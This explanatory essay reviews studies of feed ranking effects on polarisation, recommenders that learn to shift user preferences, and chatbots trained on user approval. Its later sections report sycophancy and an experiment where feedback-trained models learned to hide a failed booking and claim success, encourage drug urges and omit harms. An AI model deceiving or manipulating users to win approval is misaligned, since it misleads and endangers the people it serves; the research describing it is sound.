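In February 2023, Milli and colleagues put such questions to 806 Twitter users. Their audit compared the algorithm's first ten tweets for each user with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw both sets mixed together in random order. They said whether they wanted to see more like each tweet, and rated the emotions in it and those they felt themselves. If a tweet was political, they also rated its slant, its hostility and how it made them feel about each side.

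The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings of the chronological tweets typically varied.

| Users' rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
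| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the algorithm's average tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75. The language model GPT-4 rated the tweets similarly, so the pattern doesn't depend only on how users read them.

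Readers reported more of every emotion, including happiness, when Twitter's algorithm chose their tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected an algorithm tuned to bring people back to leave them happier and less angry. Across all topics, readers liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the chronological ones, but they valued the political tweets it picked less than the chronological ones. Yet Twitter's internal tests had shown that the algorithm increased time on the platform. Some political reading may be impulsive, which would explain this difference, but people may also have given answers that made them look good.

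The researchers then built a simulated feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring. These tweets were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in Twitter's feed. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. So a feed that follows readers' stated preferences could show them more politics they already agree with. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per reader to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side among them.

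### Switching the algorithm off and on

The audit measured feelings just after people read each tweet. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, looked for lasting changes in attitudes. Working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, they ran a randomised experiment on both platforms during the 2020 American election, in which they moved some consenting users to a feed that showed the newest posts first.

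These users spent much less time on the platforms. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. After three months, their political knowledge, disagreement over issues and affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party compared with one's own) had not changed significantly. In a related Facebook experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

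These results covered only what happens when someone switches the algorithm off, although they seemed to show that it doesn't change political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, also tested what happens when someone switches it on. In the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, they paid 4,965 of its American users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could compare those who stayed on it with those who switched to the algorithmic feed. Among the rest, they compared those who stayed on the algorithmic feed with those who switched to the chronological one.

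| Outcome, in standard deviations | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first two effects of switching on the algorithm were statistically significant. Among people new to the algorithm, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The people new to the algorithm were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime. Republicans' and independents' views seemed to shift while Democrats' stayed largely the same, but the sample was too small to be sure.

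The content of the feeds helps to explain the shift. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. It also showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched the algorithm on began following conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues calculated that if these people had gone back to a chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched the algorithm on.

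Switching the algorithm off may have had so little effect because it doesn't undo the follows that people have already made. Alternatively, people who had chosen the chronological feed, which is not X's default, may have differed from other users and so reacted differently. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits but could not rule out differences in personality.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

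A chronological feed differs from an algorithmic one in many ways. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the ranking of hostile political posts. Their browser extension sent the posts in a user's X feed to a language model, which checked the political ones for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party and support for political violence. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of what participants ordinarily saw.

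The ten-day experiment took place in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. The feeds were unaltered for the first three days. For the next seven, the researchers moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds, which cut the number those users saw by 91%. They added hostile posts at random positions in another group's feeds, which raised the number seen by 23%. Each group had its own control group with unaltered feeds.

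Afterwards, participants rated the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.1 degrees and seeing more lowered it by 2.5. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Both confidence intervals came close to zero, at 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17, so the true effects could be very small. Participants' ratings while scrolling were firmer evidence of the same pattern. Anger during scrolling moved by about five points on a 100-point scale in the expected direction, but by the day after the experiment the researchers could no longer detect a difference in emotions.

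The warmth ratings also came from that following day, so we can't tell from them how long the effect lasted. The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello pointed out in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that it might fade or build up over time.

A longer experiment suggests that a small effect can persist while the feed stays altered. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. Most of the rankings promoted posts meant to reduce hostility between the parties, and one added news from reliable sources. Averaged over the five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, and a broader index of polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations. Time spent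 fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X. Participants reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms.

### How the results fit together

The results of the re-ranking experiment by Piccardi and colleagues and the experiment by Guess and colleagues can both be right, although an expert quoted by Science Media Centre España said the first appears to contradict the second. Guess and colleagues removed Meta's algorithm, which reduced uncivil posts on Facebook but increased political and untrustworthy ones, and these changes may have had opposite effects on attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues removed hostile posts without making the other changes.

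The Meta experiment was designed to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations, roughly what Stray and colleagues found with rankings chosen largely to reduce polarisation. An effect of that size from simply removing the algorithm could have gone undetected. The finding of "no significant effect" means only that any average effect over three months was small.

X's own algorithm changed people's views on Trump and Ukraine without making them dislike the other party more, which is harder to explain. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties and hostilities are too settled to change much in a few weeks, while opinions on current events are more flexible. But hostility changed within a week in the re-ranking experiment. The algorithm may change a feed less than the researchers' extension did, although adding a fairly small number of hostile posts was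 also enough to produce an effect. For now it seems best to treat policy views and hostility as separate outcomes that can respond to different things in a feed.

These experiments all changed some people's feeds while leaving everyone else's alone. If ranking does harm mainly by changing what people write, the experiments will understate that harm, because volunteers with altered feeds will still see posts written for the old ranking. The Polish party, for example, went on the attack because the ranking had changed for all its readers, and it would have had no reason to stop if a few thousand volunteers had switched to a chronological feed. Stray and colleagues expect their own rankings to have larger effects if a platform adopted them, partly for this reason.

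Researchers can simulate changing the feed for every user, but only with strong assumptions. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated giving all users a chronological feed. This lowered retweets by an average of 1.5 per user, but raised engagement in about a third of the runs. It also spread attention more evenly among the accounts that people already retweeted. The simulated users could not discover new accounts, which seems to have been what mattered on X.

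These studies mostly don't measure several possible harms. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on life satisfaction and Stray and colleagues found none on wellbeing, but an average can hide serious harm to a few people. There is also little evidence about children, because the Twitter audit and the experiments with altered feeds recruited only adults, and the average participant in the X experiment was about 50. Different studies would be needed to examine compulsive use by teenagers, a central issue in lawsuits over feed design. Comparing two feeds also can't show what people lose by spending hours on either of them. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy and sometimes happier, but these experiments can't isolate the effect of ranking, because people who stop also give up everything else on the platform.

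### Do people simply get what they choose?

Users decide whom to follow, and some go looking for extreme material. Milli and colleagues recount studies finding that people often reached extremist YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, after years in which critics suspected the platform's recommendations of leading viewers there step by step. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a review of research on polarisation and misinformation, concludes that online echo chambers may matter less than people assume and are smaller than those offline. It also mentions an experiment in which Twitter users became more polarised after seeing posts by the other side's opinion leaders, so isolation probably doesn't explain all online hostility.

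The chronological tweets in the Twitter audit came from accounts that each person followed, so choosing to follow angry people cannot by itself explain why the algorithm's tweets were angrier. Users also said whether they wanted to see each tweet, and their answers about political tweets were mostly evidence against the idea that they wanted the angriest posts from those accounts but had no way to ask for them. The audit could not account for the algorithm's earlier influence on whom people had followed.

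The X experiment shows that the algorithm influenced people's views. Participants were assigned at random to switch the algorithm on or stay on the chronological feed, so differences in taste cannot explain why the first group's views moved. The algorithm also affected whom they followed. At the end, 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Still, they chose to follow those accounts themselves, and the weaker response among Democrats suggests that the algorithm mostly persuaded people who were already open to the message.

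Participants in the re-ranking experiment had even less say over the change. About three-quarters said the extension had no effect on their experience, yet their feelings towards the other party shifted. This shows that exposure can change people who did not choose it, but it doesn't show that engagement ranking promotes hostile posts. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts there, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. An algorithm trained on these users' engagement could learn to show them more politics without necessarily favouring the hostile kind. The Twitter audit, a year and a half earlier, did find that the algorithm amplified hostility, but the platform's ranking may have changed since.

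On Twitter (now X), at least, ranking appears to explain more of the anger in people's feeds, while their own choices explain more of the one-sidedness. Ordering tweets by users' own ratings reduced the anger, but it also reduced the number of tweets from the other political side. X's algorithm, by contrast, raised the conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw from 5.4% to 9.3%.

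## Can a system learn to change people so that they are easier to hold?

X's algorithm changed its users' opinions and whom they followed, but a feed can do that as a side effect of showing people posts they will react to. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the stronger claim that recommender systems learn to change people because the changed people click more. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing...*, he argues that the best way to get clicks is to change users' preferences "so that they become more predictable".

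Predictable users are easier to keep engaged because a feed has to guess what each person wants to see. Someone who is equally likely to want cricket or cooking on any given evening will ignore about half of the feed's guesses, while someone who always wants cricket will ignore almost none. Russell thinks that people with extreme political views are also more predictable, so he expects feeds to push users towards extremes without anyone intending it.

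In a World Economic Forum podcast, Russell explains how software with no concept of people could learn to make them easier to keep engaged. The system represents each person only as a list of items shown and items clicked. Training adjusts a policy, a rule that uses this list to choose the next item, to raise the long-term click rate.

The argument has three premises. First, the items the system shows must change what users click on later. Second, the system's reward must count those later clicks. Third, training must be able to find a sequence of items that causes that change. The experiment on X supports the first premise, at least for political opinions. Whether the other two hold depends on how a company trains its system.

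### Ten rounds with one user

Suppose a system chooses between two kinds of content for one user over ten rounds. Content that suits the user gets an average of 0.3 clicks a round. Provocative content gets only 0.2 in the first round, but it changes the user so that more provocative content gets 0.6 in each later round.

| Content | Round 1 | Each later round | Total over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
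| Suits the user | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Provocative | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5.6 |

A system that looks one step ahead compares 0.3 clicks with 0.2 and shows the content that suits the user. A system that plans over all ten rounds compares 3.0 with 5.6 and shows the provocative content. Planning over two rounds is enough, because provocation already leads by 0.8 to 0.6. Many systems discount the future, giving a click in each round a fixed fraction of the weight of a click in the round before. Provocation wins if that fraction is more than about a quarter.

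Limiting a system to looking one step ahead protects users less than one might expect. Recommenders often show a few items outside a user's usual range to test whether the user likes them. If a one-step system happens to try the provocative content, the user changes, the content now scores 0.6, and the system keeps showing it. The user ends up changed in the same way as under a system that plans further ahead, even though the one-step system had no incentive to change them.

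### Which training methods find the strategy?

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training exposes a system to this kind of incentive. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change that a system causes in its own input data, and is closely related to performative prediction. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its users like. It can also drive away the users it predicts badly, which raises its accuracy even if nobody's tastes change. The incentive to use a strategy is "hidden" if the strategy would improve the system's score but the training method does not lead the system to adopt it.

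In the simplest test, a program forecasts two random numbers in every round. Both numbers average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But forecasting more than 0.5 for the second number makes the first number exactly zero in the next round, so a worse forecast now makes a later one easier. Ordinary training, which reduces the current error, almost never led the program to do this.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes the settings that control how they all learn. With large populations, the programs often did learn the trick, although the measure of success was the same as before.

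Another test was a game in which one move earned half a point more than the other in the current round but lost a full point in the next. The researchers set the program to ignore future rewards, so it should always have made that move. Yet in three of five runs with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, it kept choosing the other, far-sighted move 80% to 90% of the time. The program usually repeated its last move, so it tended to make the far-sighted move when it was already benefiting from having made it the round before. This made the move look better than it was. Setting a system to ignore future rewards may therefore not be enough to make it short-sighted.

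Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users a type of article increased their interest in it, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. The extra change occurred only with recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, which suggests that only fairly capable systems could exploit the incentive.

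The researchers built the shifts into the simulation, so it isn't evidence that real readers behave this way. But it shows that a company could increase its influence on users by adopting a new training method, without changing what it measures.

### A recommender that polarises simulated readers

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) tested whether a recommender trained by reinforcement learning would learn to change people's political opinions. In the simulation, the recommender had 30 chances to show a reader an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. There were five kinds of reader. A strongly left-wing reader, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing articles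 from the opposing side made partisan readers more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75% chance. They based this on the Twitter experiment in which people became more polarised after seeing posts from the other side.

With left-wing readers, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of its turns on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the reader's politics. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, although these readers rarely clicked on them. For the second half of its turns, it showed left-wing articles, which the readers now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. Centrists' opinions could not shift in this simulation, and the recommender gave them what they already liked. It followed the same three phases with partisan readers whose profiles were not in its training.

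Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They define a recommender as exploiting user tampering when it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. The switch to right-wing articles for left-wing readers clearly meets this definition.

Tampering brought little benefit. A crude rule that chose sources at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever had done best, got about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy when a safer one was nearly as good. But the same result could be reassuring about real platforms, because Q-learning can find a small advantage when it has only three sources and unlimited practice, while a platform with millions of posts might never detect it.

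### Penalising changes in preference

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) proposed a way to catch the problem before release. A company would use its records of what people saw and chose to train a model of how their preferences change. It would then run a new recommender on simulated users and compare the resulting preferences with "safe" ones.

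They tried two definitions of safe. One was the preferences that users started with. The other was the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations, which the researchers call natural shifts. To penalise a recommender for moving users away from both, they trained it to raise a sum of three quantities:

engagement + value of the chosen items under initial preferences + value of the chosen items under natural preferences

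The experiments used simulated users who drifted towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The table gives average totals over a session.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
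| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up choosing things that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The one-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, the planning recommender stayed much closer to what users had originally wanted. Engagement was then about 30% lower than with unrestricted planning, and a little lower than with the one-step recommender. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

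The method also worked reasonably well when the researchers trained the recommender on the estimated model of users instead of the true one, which a real company would not have. The combined score was 15.5, compared with 16.1 with the true model and 6.3 for unpenalised planning. However, the researchers had set up the simulation so that a planning system would manipulate its users, and they had to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices. Real people's preferences may change in ways that past clicks do not reveal.

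### Do real recommenders plan?

The simulations are most relevant to platforms that optimise for the long term, which most platforms don't seem to do directly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Narayanan explains that most large platforms predict engagement from how similar users reacted to similar posts. The software finds patterns in behaviour and has almost no psychology built in. Its predictions about individuals are also not very accurate. On most platforms, people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts the algorithm recommends, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. Such a system seems unlikely to carry out a long campaign to change someone's mind.

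The person who raised the question on the Effective Altruism Forum made the related objection that changing people is difficult, so whatever today's algorithms gained from it would probably be too small to distinguish from noise, or tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like.

Some platforms have begun to use systems that do look ahead. A reply in the same discussion cites a Facebook paper on using reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send, though it was unclear whether the system worked because of planning. Carroll and colleagues cite similar work at YouTube. *RecoMind* (2025) describes growing interest in reinforcement learning for recommendations, but calls the move from existing systems costly and risky. Its method optimises satisfaction within a single session, which is too short for most opinions to change but long enough for a user to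 get into the habit of watching one more video.

### How A/B tests can select for influence

A company can favour systems that change people even if none of those systems plans ahead. Suppose it tests two versions of a feed on the user in the ten-round example. One always shows content that suits the user, and the other always shows provocative content. If the test ends after the first round, the first version wins by 0.3 to 0.2. If it runs for all ten rounds, the second wins by 5.6 to 3.0, because the longer test counts more of the user's later behaviour.

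Large tests also weaken the objection about noise. Suppose a platform gives each of two versions to a million people, and after a month 50.0% of one group and 50.2% of the other are still active. Nobody could notice that difference in any one person. Yet chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 tests, so the company would probably release the second version. According to a report quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Better Feeds* (2025), it is in the interest of platforms that depend on advertising to increase engagement "this week, this month, and this quarter". One way to pursue that is to test retention, meaning whether people keep coming back.

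Population-based training is the closest thing in the simulations to a company's A/B testing. In both, a version gets credit for the behaviour of users it has already changed. But population-based training repeatedly copies the parameters of the best-performing versions, while a company running A/B tests usually chooses between a few designs that its engineers wrote. A/B testing could favour a simple feature, such as a larger weight on replies, but it seems much less likely to produce a strategy tailored to each person, like the one Kasirzadeh and Evans found. It also can't reward a change in users that takes longer than the test.

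Like session length, retention can rise whether a change helps users or harms them. Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the competing programs among different environments so that none benefits from the changes it has caused. On a platform, this would mean regularly moving each group of users to a different version. Context swapping worked in their simple tests but not in the news simulation, so platforms could not rely on it.

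### Evidence from real platforms

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to the US Senate, based the argument on "theoretical analysis and simulations". Russell blamed the lack of large experiments on the companies' secrecy, and had earlier conceded in the podcast that the available data were suggestive but "not conclusive". In the later experiment on X, partisanship and hostility to the other party did not change. A push towards extremes would be expected to show up in those measures, but seven weeks may have been too short for them to change.

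*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides the most relevant recent evidence. It analyses a spring 2022 campaign to get people to bed on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. In a sample of 200,000 people, 18.5% of the treatment group saw a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

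The campaign backfired, raising late-night use by 14.75% in the treatment group and overall use by 2.18%. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content. Because these users rarely saw any, their behaviour gave the system no evidence that they wanted more. The reminders produced new evidence of interest, and the system then recommended more celebrity videos.

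This is good evidence that even a brief change in what people see can have lasting effects once a system learns from their reactions. It doesn't show that the system learned to change people. Employees chose to boost the videos, and the platform's ranking formula, like X's, added up predicted reactions to each item. Luo and colleagues also think the videos revealed an existing taste rather than created a new one. Viewing records alone can't fully settle that, because someone who has just acquired a taste for celebrity videos watches them much like someone who always had it.

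Other research on recommenders gives no clear answer. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, describe the evidence for those popular ideas as mixed, partly because researchers define them differently. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that even large experiments have reached opposite conclusions. *SimUSER* (2025) used language models to simulate film viewers. After browsing pages that offered only action and horror, the simulated viewers rated those genres more highly. This result may reflect what the models learned from text about people more than how people behave.

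A feed's influence also depends on how users respond. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a user who strongly opposes a policy (−1) on a platform that keeps showing them articles in favour of it (+1). If they click on everything, their opinion settles at a weighted average of the two, which is −0.4 when their original opinion has a weight of 70%. Their opinion returns to −1 if they click less and less. People who notice what a feed is doing may therefore be able to limit its influence, though the model doesn't estimate how many do.

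No published experiment on a real platform seems to have tested the whole argument. To do so, researchers could randomly assign people to two recommenders that differ only in whether training rewarded later behaviour. They would survey people's tastes and opinions before and after, then give everyone the same feed for a while to see whether the differences lasted. If the recommender rewarded for later behaviour changed people more, and in ways that made them click more, the result would directly support Russell's claim. Platforms have the users and software to run this experiment, but outsiders would find it very difficult without their help.

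### Manipulation or a change of taste?

If such an experiment found a change, the change would not necessarily be bad, since people develop new tastes all the time, often with help. A music service might play a few accessible jazz albums before a difficult one, because listeners who come to love jazz listen for longer. This would count as tampering under Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition, since the service chose the early albums for their effect on later preferences. The definition doesn't distinguish harmful steering from harmless steering.

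Comparing users with how they would otherwise have turned out has a different problem, because no alternative is obviously neutral. Using people's initial preferences as the standard penalises a recommender for teaching them anything. A random feed is hardly a natural environment, and Carroll and colleagues offer it only as an approximation. Krueger and colleagues add that removing a system's incentive to change people is different from rewarding it for keeping them the same. They usually prefer the first, so that people remain free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

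It can help to ask whether the system gave someone new information or changed what they wanted. The forum sceptic gives the example of a recommender that introduces a viewer to a YouTube channel because it predicts the viewer will then watch many more of the channel's videos. The viewer may always have wanted such a channel without knowing it existed. But the distinction isn't sharp, because watching the videos can also create a new interest.

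Asking people whether they are happy with the change is useful but not decisive, because the change may have affected their answer. It would be better to describe the strategy beforehand and ask whether they agree to it. Many listeners would happily accept the jazz plan, but few left-wing readers would agree to see a run of right-wing articles they mostly ignore so that they click more eagerly on left-wing ones afterwards.

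## What happens when a chatbot is trained on its users' approval?

A chatbot writes its own answers, whereas a feed can only select posts that other people have written. Users can rate each answer immediately, and training that rewards good ratings reinforces whatever earns them. Often that is a correct and useful answer, but people also give good ratings to answers that endorse their mistakes, praise their weak plans or leave out bad news. The best-known result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

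*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several ways researchers measure sycophancy: they test whether a chatbot agrees with false claims, endorses what a user did in a personal conflict, supports the user's politics, or accepts the user's account of a situation without question. Agreement with false claims is the easiest to score because there is a right answer. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a measure for conversations that have no right answer. Two of its components are excitement and obsequiousness, and only excitement was associated with favourable impressions of the chatbot. Sycophancy also overlapped with empathy, so a company that trains a chatbot to seem warmer may also make it more sycophantic.

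### How training turns approval into agreement

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks typically shape a chatbot through a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people will like a response. The company collects conversations that users have rated and trains the reward model on them. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the chatbot's responses to new prompts. Without a reward model, the company could train the chatbot only on responses that somebody had rated, and users rate very few.

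The reward model picks up whatever tends to distinguish liked responses from disliked ones. If users more often like responses that agree with them, agreement will raise the score even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training then amplifies this bias. In an idealised version of the training,

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e<sup>β × reward</sup>

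where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Take a chatbot that initially agrees with a certain mistake 20% of the time and corrects it the rest of the time. If people prefer the agreeing answer to the correction 73% of the time, a standard reward model will score agreement about one point higher. The table shows how often the chatbot will agree with the mistake after training, and what would happen if agreement scored one point lower instead.

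| Strength of training (β) | Agreement scores 1 point higher | Agreement scores 1 point lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 2 | 65% | 3% |
| 3 | 83% | 1% |

So the same procedure can make a chatbot more or less sycophantic, depending on which answer scores higher. To measure how often agreement scores higher, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the best-scoring response from larger sets increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

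Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They did not test this, but thumbs-up clicks do come from the person who wrote the prompt. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of one point would be just enough to stop training from raising the rate of agreement. The penalty requires software that reliably detects agreement, which is difficult when a response agrees only by leaving something out.

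Sycophancy has sources other than rewarding approval. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from freshly pretrained ones to finished products. Every pretrained model deferred to claims in the prompt. That makes some sense for a text predictor, since a statement early in a document is usually a clue to what comes later. The habit of dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from pretrained models but appeared in every post-trained one, including those that had so far only learned to imitate example responses. This habit can therefore begin before any training on people's preferences.

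### Approval, long conversations and return visits

A company that wants people to like its chatbot could reward it for good ratings, long conversations or return visits. Experiments with real users show that these goals can conflict.

Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes an early attempt by the company to make conversations longer. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, further trained on fiction. It wrote four possible replies to each message, and a small reward model chose which one to send. This was not reinforcement learning, because the chatbot itself did not change.

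The reward model learned from what users did. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one, and a third predicted both. Over 30 days, the company compared chatbots using each version with one that had no reward model, giving each chatbot to a separate group of new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
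|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back. Perhaps a reply can provoke another message without making the user want to return the next day. Star ratings were a weak target. About 84% of ratings were already the maximum of four stars, and choosing replies likely to get four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error, compared with up to 70% in the company's other tests.

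These results are dated, because GPT-J was far weaker than current models. The paper is also unfinished, with some results still written as "X%". None of its measures shows whether the users were better off.

Meta later trained a chatbot on approval directly. Users of its Meta AI assistant can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a message, and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight the hearts had alongside helpfulness and safety, and released them to randomly chosen users.

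| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Training made the chatbot more cheerful and increased hearts most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. It also made the chatbot say goodbye more often. People often leave a heart as a conversation ends, so the reward model had learned to favour farewells. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the larger weight sometimes said "bye" repeatedly to users who typed something unclear.

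Training on approval therefore encouraged Meta's chatbot to end conversations, while Chai had selected for replies that kept them going. Approval was more closely related to return visits. New users who gave hearts to ten percentage points more of the chatbot's replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, since people who like a chatbot for any reason tend to both give hearts and come back.

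Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalised proper refusals, because users rarely reward a refusal. They relied on the separate helpfulness and safety rewards to compensate.

### Learning which users to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval could produce something worse than cheerful farewells, which are fairly harmless. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their scenarios. It talked with other language models that simulated users and gave its responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely. They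 repeated the process with the updated model until its ratings stopped improving.

The researchers chose four settings in which they expected users to reward bad behaviour.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: the user describes an urge, such as to take drugs | Support for the urge | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking: a booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or put the user off the trip |
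| Advice: the user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Harmful acts that the user then enjoyed | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics: the user's question reveals an opinion | Strong agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

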